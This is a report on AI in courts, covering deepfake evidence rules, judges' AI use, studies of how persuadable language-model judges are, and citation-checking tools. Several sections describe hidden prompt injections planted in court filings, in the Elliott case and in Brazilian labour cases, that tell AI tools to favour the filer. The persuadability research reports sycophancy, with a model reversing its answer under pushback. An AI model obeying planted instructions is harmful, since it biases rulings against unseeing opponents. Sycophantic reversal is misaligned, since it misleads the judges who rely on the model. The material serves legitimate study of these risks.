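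The same survey is the main evidence that a new rule may be premature. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who replied had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, Brinsa reports. In 2025 the committee kept the draft in reserve so that it could act quickly if problems arose, according to *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. But the survey counts only challenges, so it misses fakes that nobody questioned. It also leaves out state courts, and a Virginia judge has described family cases there as a hotbed for fabricated images.

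In a more serious failure, described in one reply to the survey, an informant in Texas gave the federal government fabricated recordings that were convincing enough to get someone indicted. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the fabrication emerged in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings. Draft Rule 901(c) covers only AI fabrications, so a defendant who could prove that such a recording was staged, but not that AI had produced it, would have to rely on the ordinary rule.

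Brinsa mainly objects that courts will come to depend on a file's history, which companies often control. The manufacturer can produce records from its own telephone system, while the woman may have only a forwarded copy without the original data. She could lose genuine evidence because she did not keep the right file. An individual targeted by a forgery may also be unable to afford the expert needed for the first step. Before deciding, a judge could reduce both problems by ordering whoever holds the original file or records to produce them.

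### Where the rules stand

The committee discussed both drafts again in October 2026. LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, said in its submission *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that the meeting's purpose was to decide whether the rules were necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid disagreement over how to define AI and how much work the rules would create for litigants.

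If the committee revived its deepfake rule and published a draft for comment in August 2027, the rule could not normally take effect before December 2029. Until then, federal judges can apply Rule 901, exclude unfairly prejudicial evidence, and sanction people who knowingly submit fakes.

Other authorities may act sooner. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the committee expected to release the text in November 2026. Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. This duty could stop a lawyer from passing on a client's forgery without asking questions, but it does not cover people who represent themselves.

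## What happens when the court itself reads with AI?

Judges and their staff also use AI to search for law, summarise filings, sort cases and draft orders. When they do, software processes the parties' documents before the judge reads them, and sometimes the judge reads only the summary. A party can then gain an advantage by influencing the software, and the judge and the opponent might not notice.

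### How many courts use AI?

In a 2025 survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, 17 per cent of the American state court judges and staff who replied said their court used generative AI. Individual judges seem to be adopting AI faster than their courts. In a Northwestern University survey published in 2026, about 60 per cent of 112 federal judges had used at least one AI tool for judicial work, but only about 22 per cent did so daily or weekly. The researchers had invited 502 judges, so the figures could be too high if judges who use AI were more willing to reply.

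Brazil has gone much further, partly because its courts had about 80 million pending cases at the end of 2024. Its Supreme Court introduced a system called MARIA that year to draft summaries and reports. In a 2024 survey by the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, about half of the judges who replied had used generative AI. According to Marques in *Prompt injection*, all of Brazil's labour courts use a tool called Galileu to help draft rulings. A party that learns how to influence Galileu could use the same method in labour courts across the country.

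### Two orders that American judges withdrew

In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a ruling that had let shareholders' fraud claims against the drug company CorMedix go ahead. The company's lawyer had written to him that it contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of several cases. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The original order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

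The judges did not explain what had happened until October, after Senator Charles Grassley wrote to them. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against chambers policy. One of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said staff had released the documents before the usual checks.

Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law, so the errors do not seem to have changed the result. Nor had any party tried to influence the software. But AI-generated text reached the public docket without a proper check, and a summary that favoured one side could go unchecked too. It would also be harder to catch than a bad quotation, which the lawyers in these cases could look up, because they would not have seen a summary that stayed in the judge's chambers.

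### How much does a better advocate sway a model?

If the judge's software responds to skilful writing, the party with the better writer gains an advantage. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis tested how large that advantage could be. They used 15 appeals that had split the real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A split decision suggests that competent lawyers could reasonably have argued for either result.

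Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words. The researchers then tested 20 model set-ups as judges, some of which were the same model given different amounts of time to reason. In each of about 24,000 trials, the judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and chose a winner. Because the researchers paired the arguments at random, each advocate was equally likely to have the stronger side of a case.

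They defined pairwise persuadability as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, the score is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means that they won equally often, and 0.5 means that one of them won every time. Even a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 on average over 100 trials, because chance rarely produces an exactly even split.

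Every set-up was persuadable to a degree that chance could not explain. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 per cent to over 90 per cent of trials, depending on the judge model. The table shows results for five of the set-ups. The last column comes from a separate test in which the judge model first decided a case from the facts alone and then received an argument for the opposite result.

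| Judge model | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Outcome changed when the order of argument was reversed | Decision changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

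GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, seems to judge more or less at random, even though the first column makes it look the most independent. Good and bad advocates win about equally often if a judge has firm views and often rules the same way whoever argues, but also if the judge cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5 nano seems closer to the second case, since it changed most of its decisions when the researchers reversed the order of the arguments or gave it only one side. A court that chose its software by the persuadability score alone could end up with the worst judge.

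Across all 20 set-ups, reversing the order changed between 11 and 58 per cent of outcomes. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received no arguments, it gave its most common answer 92 per cent of the time, so two runs could disagree in up to about 15 per cent of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), more than the 11 per cent of outcomes that changed with the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistent 97 per cent of the time. Inconsistency would explain disagreement in at most 6 per cent of its cases, so order probably did affect its decisions.

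Claude also changed its answer in 55 per cent of cases when the researchers showed it its own earlier answer and then argued against it, compared with 11 per cent when they presented the opposing argument as a fresh question. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. A judge who disputes a chatbot's first answer may therefore mistake its new answer for independent support.

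### Legal substance or good writing?

Judges are supposed to change their minds when they hear a good legal point, so persuadability is not always a fault. To separate legal content from style, Suttle and Lillis had each of two advocate models argue against a copy of itself, and gave only one copy a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51 to 68 per cent, so legal content seems to matter. The summary made more difference to GPT-4o, the weaker advocate.

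Better points do not fully explain why stronger advocates won. If they did, giving every advocate the real lawyers' points should have removed most of the stronger advocates' lead. Doing this reduced average persuadability in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but none of these changes was large enough to rule out chance. The judge models also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last.

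Among the judge models, the four set-ups using Alibaba's Qwen tended to favour the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. Arguments that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. That may be because advocates turn to purpose when the wording is against them, so lawyers would not necessarily do better by focusing on wording.

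These results probably overstate how much advocacy would matter in ordinary cases, because Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose close ones. Developers have also released stronger models since, and the larger models in this study were much harder to sway with a one-sided argument. Suttle and Lillis did not give the same arguments to human judges, so their results don't show whether a model is easier to persuade than a person.

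The two advocates that usually differed most, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, were released by the same company about a year and a half apart. If the injured woman drafted her brief with an old model and the heater manufacturer used a new one, the manufacturer could gain an advantage before a court that relied on AI, even without a better lawyer. Cheap access to good models would shrink that gap. A richer party that knew which model the court used would still have another advantage, because it could test hundreds of drafts on that model and file the most successful one, which it could not do with a human judge.

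### A model that followed precedent

AI might also protect courts from some kinds of persuasion. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal in which 31 federal judges had been more lenient to a sympathetic defendant. They ran each of the four versions of the case 25 times. GPT-4o's decisions did not depend on whether the defendant was sympathetic. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, it upheld the conviction every time, while only 40 per cent of the judges did. Three of the judges gave reasons that contradicted their decisions, which GPT-4o never did, although the judges had only an hour to decide.

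GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the judges did, but it still upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time when precedent pointed towards reversal. Posner and Saran suspect it is biased towards agreeing with the lower court, which would favour whoever won at trial.

The result also depended on the model and its instructions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, the defendant's character affected its answers. They repeated the experiment in 14 other set-ups, mostly with newer models. In 12 of these, the model decided more like the law students in the earlier research than like the judges, but Llama 4 Scout and one version of GPT-4.1 were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed subtle details about the defendant because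 it received only summaries of the longest documents. That explanation is doubtful, since the details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which it received in full.

GPT-4o decided much as the students did, but Posner and Saran do not conclude that it was the better judge. They think few people would prefer students to experienced judges, and they argue that judges sometimes depart from a rule for good reasons, such as avoiding an unjust result. But students could still be better than judges at ignoring irrelevant facts, even if they are worse at the rest of the job, and that skill would be useful to a court worried about emotional appeals.

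Posner and Saran varied the defendant and the precedent but not the quality of the briefs, while Suttle and Lillis varied the advocates and kept the facts the same. A defendant's remorse could therefore have no effect on a model's decision even if a better-written brief does. Replacing a judge's first reading with an AI summary might reduce the influence of sympathy but increase the influence of whatever kind of writing affects the model's output.

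### Text that only the software notices

A party can also try to influence a court's AI tool without making an argument. In a prompt injection, a document contains text that people are unlikely to notice but that software may treat as an instruction. Schlegel, an American judge, raised this possibility as a "thought exercise" in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* before any American court had dealt with it. He worried that a court's software might process one document while the judge read another.

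The first known American ruling on hidden AI instructions in court filings came in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* on 6 August 2026. Matthew Elliott, representing himself, had accused the company of privacy violations and discrimination. In July he filed two documents with hidden instructions that told AI tools to side with him. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd blank spaces while reviewing the file on paper, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). The judge ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid more messages in later filings, including a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants video.

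*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the court does not use AI to process documents, so the instructions could not have influenced it. They might have affected the company's lawyers, who could have used AI to summarise the filings. Elliott said he had been auditing the court's systems. He argued that his text would do nothing unless the court used AI, in which case it would expose that use. But the court's software might then have produced a biased summary before anyone noticed the text. He also could have tested whether software was reading his documents without asking for a result in his favour.

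Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, because the other side could not see or answer it. He wrote that anyone trying to influence a ruling must do so openly, where the opponent can respond, and likened Elliott's conduct to having an automated agent secretly contact a juror. Hidden text is in one respect worse than an improper letter, because a judge can recognise the letter and tell both sides, but may never learn that hidden text has biased a summary.

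Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott's case can continue, but he must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, explain that the judge distinguished this case from one in which Connecticut's Supreme Court had sanctioned a lawyer for fabricated citations, because he considered that lawyer negligent and Elliott's conduct deliberate. Spader did not object to litigants using AI honestly, and Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* quotes him as welcoming its use to prepare filings.

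### The Brazilian cases

Spader found no American precedent, so he cited a Brazilian labour case as an illustration. On 12 May 2026, a court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, ruled on a worker's claim for unpaid wages and overtime. Marques reports that Galileu, the labour courts' drafting tool, had revealed a hidden instruction in the claim. The judge referred the worker's two lawyers for professional discipline and fined them 10 per cent of the amount claimed, about R$84,000 according to *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* (Sofia, 2026).

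The employer had not responded to the claim, according to OAB-MT, a state branch of Brazil's bar association. That left no opposing lawyer to notice the hidden text. The judge punished the worker's lawyers but still granted part of the claim.

Other Brazilian courts have dealt with similar conduct. PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) describes fines totalling R$32,800 in the state of Paraíba. Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reports that the state bar in Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer while it investigated him. The Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, a regional labour appeal court, imposed a fine and ordered disciplinary and criminal inquiries.

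Brazil's Supreme Court fined a lawyer R$5,000 in October 2026, after its technical staff found a hidden instruction in a filing for a man accused over the January 2023 attacks on government buildings in Brasília. The lawyer denied inserting it, saying he had only filed a document another professional had given him and that in a large firm nobody could tell who had written it (Freitas and Ramalho, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado por usar comando oculto de IA em petição*). His signature makes him responsible for the filing, but it does not prove he knew about the instruction. Lawyers who copy text from colleagues or clients may need to check for hidden content as well as false citations.

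None of these courts reported that a hidden instruction had changed a decision. This is only modestly reassuring, because a successful instruction would be the least likely to be discovered. Detection also depended on different safeguards, with Spader reading on paper and the Brazilian labour court relying on software. CIJMG (2026), a research centre of the Minas Gerais state courts, considers the judge's caution and continuous control the most effective barrier. This works if the judge reads the original document, but a judge who checks only whether a summary sounds reasonable could easily miss the manipulation.

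### What judges may do with AI

On 31 July 2025, shortly after Neals and Wingate withdrew their orders, the federal judiciary's administrative office circulated interim guidance on AI. It allows judges and staff to use and test AI tools but warns against letting the tools make decisions. It also recommends that they check anything the tools produce and consider whether to disclose their use. The guidance is advisory, and each court can set its own policy. The intern in Neals's chambers broke an existing policy, so a policy may not be enough without supervision.

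A binding California rule requires state courts to adopt an AI policy if they allow staff to use generative AI. The rule does not cover judges' use of AI in deciding cases, and the state has only a non-binding standard for that. English guidance, revised in October 2025, warns judges about hidden text and advises against using AI for legal research. In Brazil, a 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice makes judges fully responsible for decisions they draft with AI and requires human review.

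Neither England nor Brazil generally requires judges to disclose their use of AI to the parties, but some judges do. In 2025, the English tax judge Christopher McNall said he had used Microsoft Copilot to summarise documents in a procedural dispute, and stressed that the decision was his own.

Judges can reasonably argue against having to disclose their use of AI, because they have never had to publish their law clerks' memoranda and losing parties might use every disclosure as grounds for an appeal. But a clerk's biases affect only one judge's cases, while a popular model's could affect thousands. Courts could reduce this problem by publishing which tools they use and for which tasks, without revealing how they reached any particular decision. That would also help litigants manipulate the tools or tailor their drafts to them, so courts would need to test the tools thoroughly first.

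The European Union's AI Act will require such testing. It treats AI as high-risk if a court uses it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Developers must make these systems accurate, resistant to inputs designed to mislead them, and open to human oversight. Courts must assign trained staff to provide that oversight. These duties do not cover purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments.

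It also has an exception for some systems that perform only a preparatory task. A developer might argue that a tool for summarising briefs qualifies, although a biased summary could influence the judge as much as a biased recommendation. The high-risk duties were due to apply to courts' AI from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

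## Which defences could hold up against cheap, tailored persuasion at scale?

Testing a court's own software protects against only one route of influence. Most other defences depend on a person examining each filing, juror or sponsor. A judge has to decide on a sanction, a lawyer to question a juror, and a clerk to read an amicus brief's disclosure. A defence against cheap persuasion has to keep working if the volume of persuasion grows tenfold. It also matters who pays for the defence, whom it shuts out and how easily someone can get round it.

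### How software checks a citation

Checking whether a cited case exists is among the easiest jobs to automate because American citations follow a fixed format. For example, in *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), 997 is the volume, 762 is the case's first page and 767 is the page that supports the lawyer's point.

Liu and colleagues, who measured how often ChatGPT's models invent cases, also built an AI agent that checks citations. It works in four steps:

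1. It lists every citation in a passage, along with any quotation and the legal claim that the citation is meant to support.
2. It looks up the volume and page in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and checks that the case there has the same name. If it finds nothing, it can search the web.
3. It opens the judgment and searches for the quoted words.
4. It compares the judgment with the claim, then marks each item correct, false or still pending.

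To test the agent, the researchers took 1,000 passages from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 case summaries written by older language models, most of them wrong, and used 390 of the 1,300 items for the test. The table shows results for GPT-5 in the researchers' agent and for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent.

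| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| The name and reference number belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| A word or two of a quotation is wrong | 95% | 72% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83% | 66% |
| The page number is wrong | 53% | 4% |
| *Share of all flags that were false alarms* | *59%* | *24%* |

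GPT-5 caught every invented case, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. Errors were far more common in the test than they are likely to be in real briefs, so the share of false alarms would be even higher in ordinary use.

Newer, stronger models would still face gaps in the free databases. About one in ten citations in the original briefs was missing from CourtListener. In the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, flagged two-thirds of these missing but genuine citations as false, GPT-5 flagged a quarter, and Claude flagged 11 per cent. A simple program that flagged every citation it could not find would raise about two false alarms in an honest brief with 20 citations. Free copies of judgments often lack the printed page numbers too, which helps to explain the poor results on citations to the wrong page.

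Canada has a better foundation for checking, because the free database CanLII covers most of its judgments. Even so, CanLII does not let AI agents search it, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

Checking can also help careful lawyers. The GPT-5 agent found more than ten human errors in the original briefs, including a citation to volume 216 of a series instead of volume 276. Hicks describes free checking tools from Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announced another for lawyers.

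### Why a misdescribed case is harder to catch

Checking that a cited case exists cannot reveal whether someone has misdescribed it, so the check is easy to evade. Reading the judgment may not show whether the citation is sound either. Lawyers often argue by analogy, so a judgment may support a claim it never states directly, while a bad citation may be to a judgment on the right subject that decided a different question.

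Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, measured how well models catch such errors by altering real citations. Fourteen model set-ups each received a passage and the text of the cited source, then judged whether the source supported the passage. They detected 93 to 100 per cent of the errors when Verma substituted an unrelated case, and 74 to 93 per cent when the substitute was another case cited nearby in the same document. When only the page number changed, they detected 37 to 61 per cent of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs. The models often accepted a page because it discussed the right topic. Instructing them to check for support on that exact page increased both the errors they detected and their false alarms.

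A wrong page number may be only a slip. Replacing the cited case with a nearby one is more like the kind of error that could mislead a judge, and the best models caught most of these substitutions. But Verma gave the models the source text, which a real checker would first have to find. People also disagree about such citations. Three legal analysts who judged the same 20 were unanimous on 17.

### False alarms in a busy court

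Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs a month with 20 citations each, and 200 of the 20,000 citations give the wrong page. The table uses the error rates Verma measured on briefs and assumes a clerk needs five minutes to investigate each flag.

| Model | Real errors found | False alarms | Share of flags that are real errors | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 108 | 1,069 | 9% | 98 hours |
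| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 165 | 2,356 | 7% | 210 hours |
| GPT-4o | 159 | 10,058 | 2% | 851 hours |

Even Claude, which has the fewest false alarms, would wrongly flag 5.4 per cent of sound citations. If its mistakes were independent, about two-thirds of flawless briefs with 20 citations would receive at least one false flag (1 − 0.946²⁰ ≈ 0.67). With ten times as many briefs, checking Claude's flags would take about 980 hours a month, the work of six full-time employees. A court that rejected filings based on these flags would turn away far more honest people than careless ones.

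The court could instead send the flags back to the filer before a judge sees the document. Someone with 20 sound citations would have about one false alarm to clear up, and the court would pay mainly for the software. This could still work if filings rose tenfold, because each filer would deal with their own flags. Liu and colleagues propose screening at or before filing, but no court appears to have published a test of it. Clearing up flags would be hardest for people without a legal database, who may be unable to open the cited case.

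Other proposals would make filers show that the cases they cite exist. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* suggests that filers attach a copy of each cited case, which the court's filing system would match against the list of authorities. Another National Law Review article proposes requiring a link from each citation to an authoritative source. Either rule should expose most invented cases. But the court's software would have to compare attachments with an official copy, because lawyers can fake those too, as the lawyers in *Mata* did when questioned about their fake cases. Neither rule would reveal that a lawyer had misdescribed a real case.

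If courts do the checking themselves, the public pays for it. In *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget*, Slomanson (2026) warns that emerging rules in California could strain judges' limited resources.

### Fees, length limits, identity checks and pre-filing orders

Courts can also try to restore two things that once limited persuasion, the money and effort it took and the ability to tell who was behind it. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, calls fees, pleading standards and similar rules "legal thermostats" because judges and legislatures tighten them when caseloads rise. He expects AI to weaken the rules that limit cases by requiring people to write.

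Since two U.S. Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, a federal complaint has had to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. Arbel compares this requirement to a "proof of work", since people who doubt their own case are less likely to put in the effort. A chatbot can now do that work in minutes, and may invent facts that make a weak claim look plausible. Research Arbel cites found that the stricter standard had little effect except on plaintiffs without lawyers.

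The table applies the four tests to other measures. Courts already use fees, length limits and pre-filing orders, while stricter identity checks are largely untried.

| Measure | If volume grows tenfold | Who pays | Whom it shuts out | Cheap way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing fee | Still works, but only once per case | The filer | People who are short of cash but don't qualify for a waiver | Filing many motions in one case |
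| Page or word limit | Works if the court also limits the number of documents | The filer, in editing time | People with complicated cases and little writing skill | Splitting an argument across several documents |
| Identity check | Works if software does the checking | The court and the filer | People without identity documents or with a reason to hide | Paying a real person to sign |
| Pre-filing order | Weakens, because a judge must justify each order | The court | The person restricted, who may later have a valid claim | Filing in another court or through someone else |

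Britain's employment tribunals began charging fees of up to £1,200 in 2013, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, though it should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred weak claims. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they obstructed access to justice.

Filing a federal civil case in the United States costs $405, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. The fee should discourage someone with a 1 per cent chance of winning $20,000, because that claim is worth only $200 on average. It also stops someone with a 50 per cent chance of winning the same sum who can't raise $405 and doesn't get a waiver. But a company filing hundreds of debt claims could treat the fee as a routine expense.

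Length limits have some experimental support. AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers limited it to human speed and length, though this was in conversation, not written briefs. Arbel considers word limits crude, because writing briefly takes skill and AI is good at summarising. This is a strong objection if the aim is to keep AI-written text out of court, but a page limit still restricts how much a judge has to read per motion, whoever wrote it.

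A limit on each document does little if a litigant can keep filing more. Donald Sauve, a Minnesota man who used ChatGPT and Claude to sue his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge, added 50 filings to his second complaint. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case and ordered that any further filings from him be "shredded without any additional notice", The Decoder reports.

Pre-filing orders usually leave more room for a valid claim, because a repeat litigant can still sue after getting permission. Mohamed and Curran cite a July 2026 order against Vivek Shah, who had repeatedly sued companies over digital privacy. It covers only new privacy claims in one federal district in California, and he has appealed. Orders this narrow protect the right to sue, but they leave the litigant free to file in other courts. They also don't affect one-time filers, and most of the AI-flagged complaints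 Cohen-Sasson found came from people new to his sample.

Identity checks would make it harder to file under an invented identity, as campaigners did with millions of comments to a government agency. But courts already know who most litigants are. Identity checks would not stop a real person from signing AI-written text, and they would not affect people who send covert advertising to jurors, because those people never file anything.

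### The access-to-justice objection

These measures can easily treat people without lawyers as the problem. Georgetown Law objects that describing them as a burden blames them for using the one resource they can afford. Arbel worries that people who reach a court for the first time will find higher fees and narrower rights. He thinks banning AI would be worse, because it would hurt the people with the most to gain from it. Cohen-Sasson adds that a ban might be hard to monitor and enforce evenly.

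Free lawyers are not a ready substitute. Since 2017, New York City has guaranteed them to low-income tenants facing eviction, but a legal aid lawyer told the New York Times that up to half of those tenants still come to court without one.

Fee waivers address part of the objection by letting a court charge most filers without excluding the poorest. Federal judges must dismiss a fee-waived case at any stage if it is frivolous or has no legal basis, so a check on the merits replaces the fee. But that check takes staff time, which grows with the number of cases.

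Standard forms help by prompting people to state what happened, when, and what harm it caused, facts that chatbots often fail to draw out. Staff also know where to look for each answer. But forms save little time if people attach hundreds of pages to them.

Courts could also provide their own AI help. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that people without lawyers lack procedural knowledge, and that general-purpose AI does not reliably fill the gap. Alaska's court system tried to fill it with AVA, a chatbot for people handling a dead relative's estate, developed with help from the National Center for State Courts. The project was supposed to take three months but took more than a year, partly because early versions made things up. One suggested seeking help from the alumni of an Alaska law school, although the state has no law school. A court that offers such a tool must keep testing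 it, because people will reasonably treat its answers as official.

Written guidance is cheaper. Liu and colleagues point out that New Jersey's December 2024 guide for self-represented litigants does not mention AI. They want such guides to explain that chatbots invent cases, what penalties can follow from citing them, and how to check a citation for free.

### Adding capacity

Hiring more judges and staff shuts nobody out and is hard to evade, but the cost rises roughly in line with the caseload. Arbel thinks AI could plausibly double the volume of litigation. He calculates that even if Congress and other funders gave the federal courts the entire $2.7 billion that supports civil legal aid, the courts' $9.4 billion budget would grow by only about 30 per cent.

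He therefore wants courts to use AI themselves, mainly to summarise documents and answer judges' questions about them. He argues that the software, unlike a litigant, has no stake in the case. Having no stake does not protect a court from a party who manipulates the summary with hidden text, or whose writing the model happens to be biased towards.

The economists Anand Shah and Joshua Levy suggest three ways to add court capacity, according to The Decoder. Federal judges could have more freedom to draft rulings with AI, magistrate judges could take more of the simple cases, and a new lower tier of courts could handle the simplest cases "mostly with AI". These changes could achieve only so much, because judges' time remains the final bottleneck as long as people want human beings to decide cases, according to an essay on the website AI as Normal Technology.

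Researchers have tested AI triage in which a human makes the decision more thoroughly, in debt collection. The Superior Court of Los Angeles reviews up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each request, although a file runs to about 55 pages and the law sets more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 granted requests. It found that the court should have refused 4 per cent outright and reduced the amount in 10 per cent, and that 32 per cent contained errors the plaintiff should have corrected first.

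The researchers built a tool called the Default Assistant with the court's judges and attorneys. For each requirement, such as whether the debt buyer sued within four years of the last payment, a language model extracts relevant quotations and tables from the file. Ordinary software then discards any that don't appear in the file. The model writes a recommendation with links to the evidence, and a person decides.

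Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, some with the tool and some without. Those who had the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26 per cent less time. They caught 17 of 18 requests for too much money, compared with 11 for the other group. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation that unaided reviewers would have rejected, but they caught most of the tool's mistakes.

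The students had ten minutes per case instead of four, and most court staff have far more experience, so the tool still needs a trial in a working court. It looks most useful where the other side is absent, as in Los Angeles debt cases, where only 6 per cent of defendants respond. But a 26 per cent time saving would let the same staff review only about 35 per cent more cases (1 ÷ 0.74). That would help a great deal with today's caseload but would not be enough to handle a tenfold increase.

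Courts can save more time by doing less in each case. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal has handled small claims online since 2017. An automated guide asks people questions about their dispute, the parties try to settle, and a tribunal member decides whatever they can't settle, usually from written submissions. In Germany, the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart has used an AI assistant called OLGA to sort thousands of similar diesel emissions appeals, which judges then decide. These systems suit small or repetitive claims, but they depend heavily on written material, which AI produces easily. A tribunal that seldom holds hearings also has fewer chances to discover that a party doesn't understand or believe what they filed.

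### Juries, professional judges and judge-led procedure

No study appears to have compared how vulnerable different legal systems are to AI-scaled persuasion, but their procedures suggest where each would be vulnerable. American civil courts are the most exposed to persuasion outside the court record, because advertisers can reach a whole jury pool. For material in the record, these courts rely mainly on the opposing side to challenge claims, so they are weakest when a claim goes unanswered or the other side has no lawyer.

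In England, the loser of a civil case usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, which discourages weak lawsuits. But the rule doesn't usually apply to small claims, has little effect on people with no money to lose, and can deter people of modest means from bringing good claims.

German judges lead more of the process. They decide which disputed facts need proof, question witnesses first and usually appoint the expert. A judge can therefore narrow a sprawling AI-written claim early, and a party gains less from hiring a persuasive expert. German judges must also apply the law whether or not the parties cite it correctly, which makes an invented precedent less useful but leaves more of the checking to the court. But because so much depends on the judge, a misleading summary that reached the judge could do more damage than it would where lawyers control the evidence.

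Caseload may matter as much as procedure. Brazil also relies on professional judges in civil cases, but each receives 8.4 times as many new cases as a European judge, according to Chambers' *The AI Arms Race in the Courts*. The paper also describes consumer cases in which automated claims meet automated responses. Ferrari (2026) attributes Brazil's lead in court AI to strong central governance and a shared commitment to digital records. A weakness in a shared tool can affect many courts, but central control makes it easier to fix in all of them.
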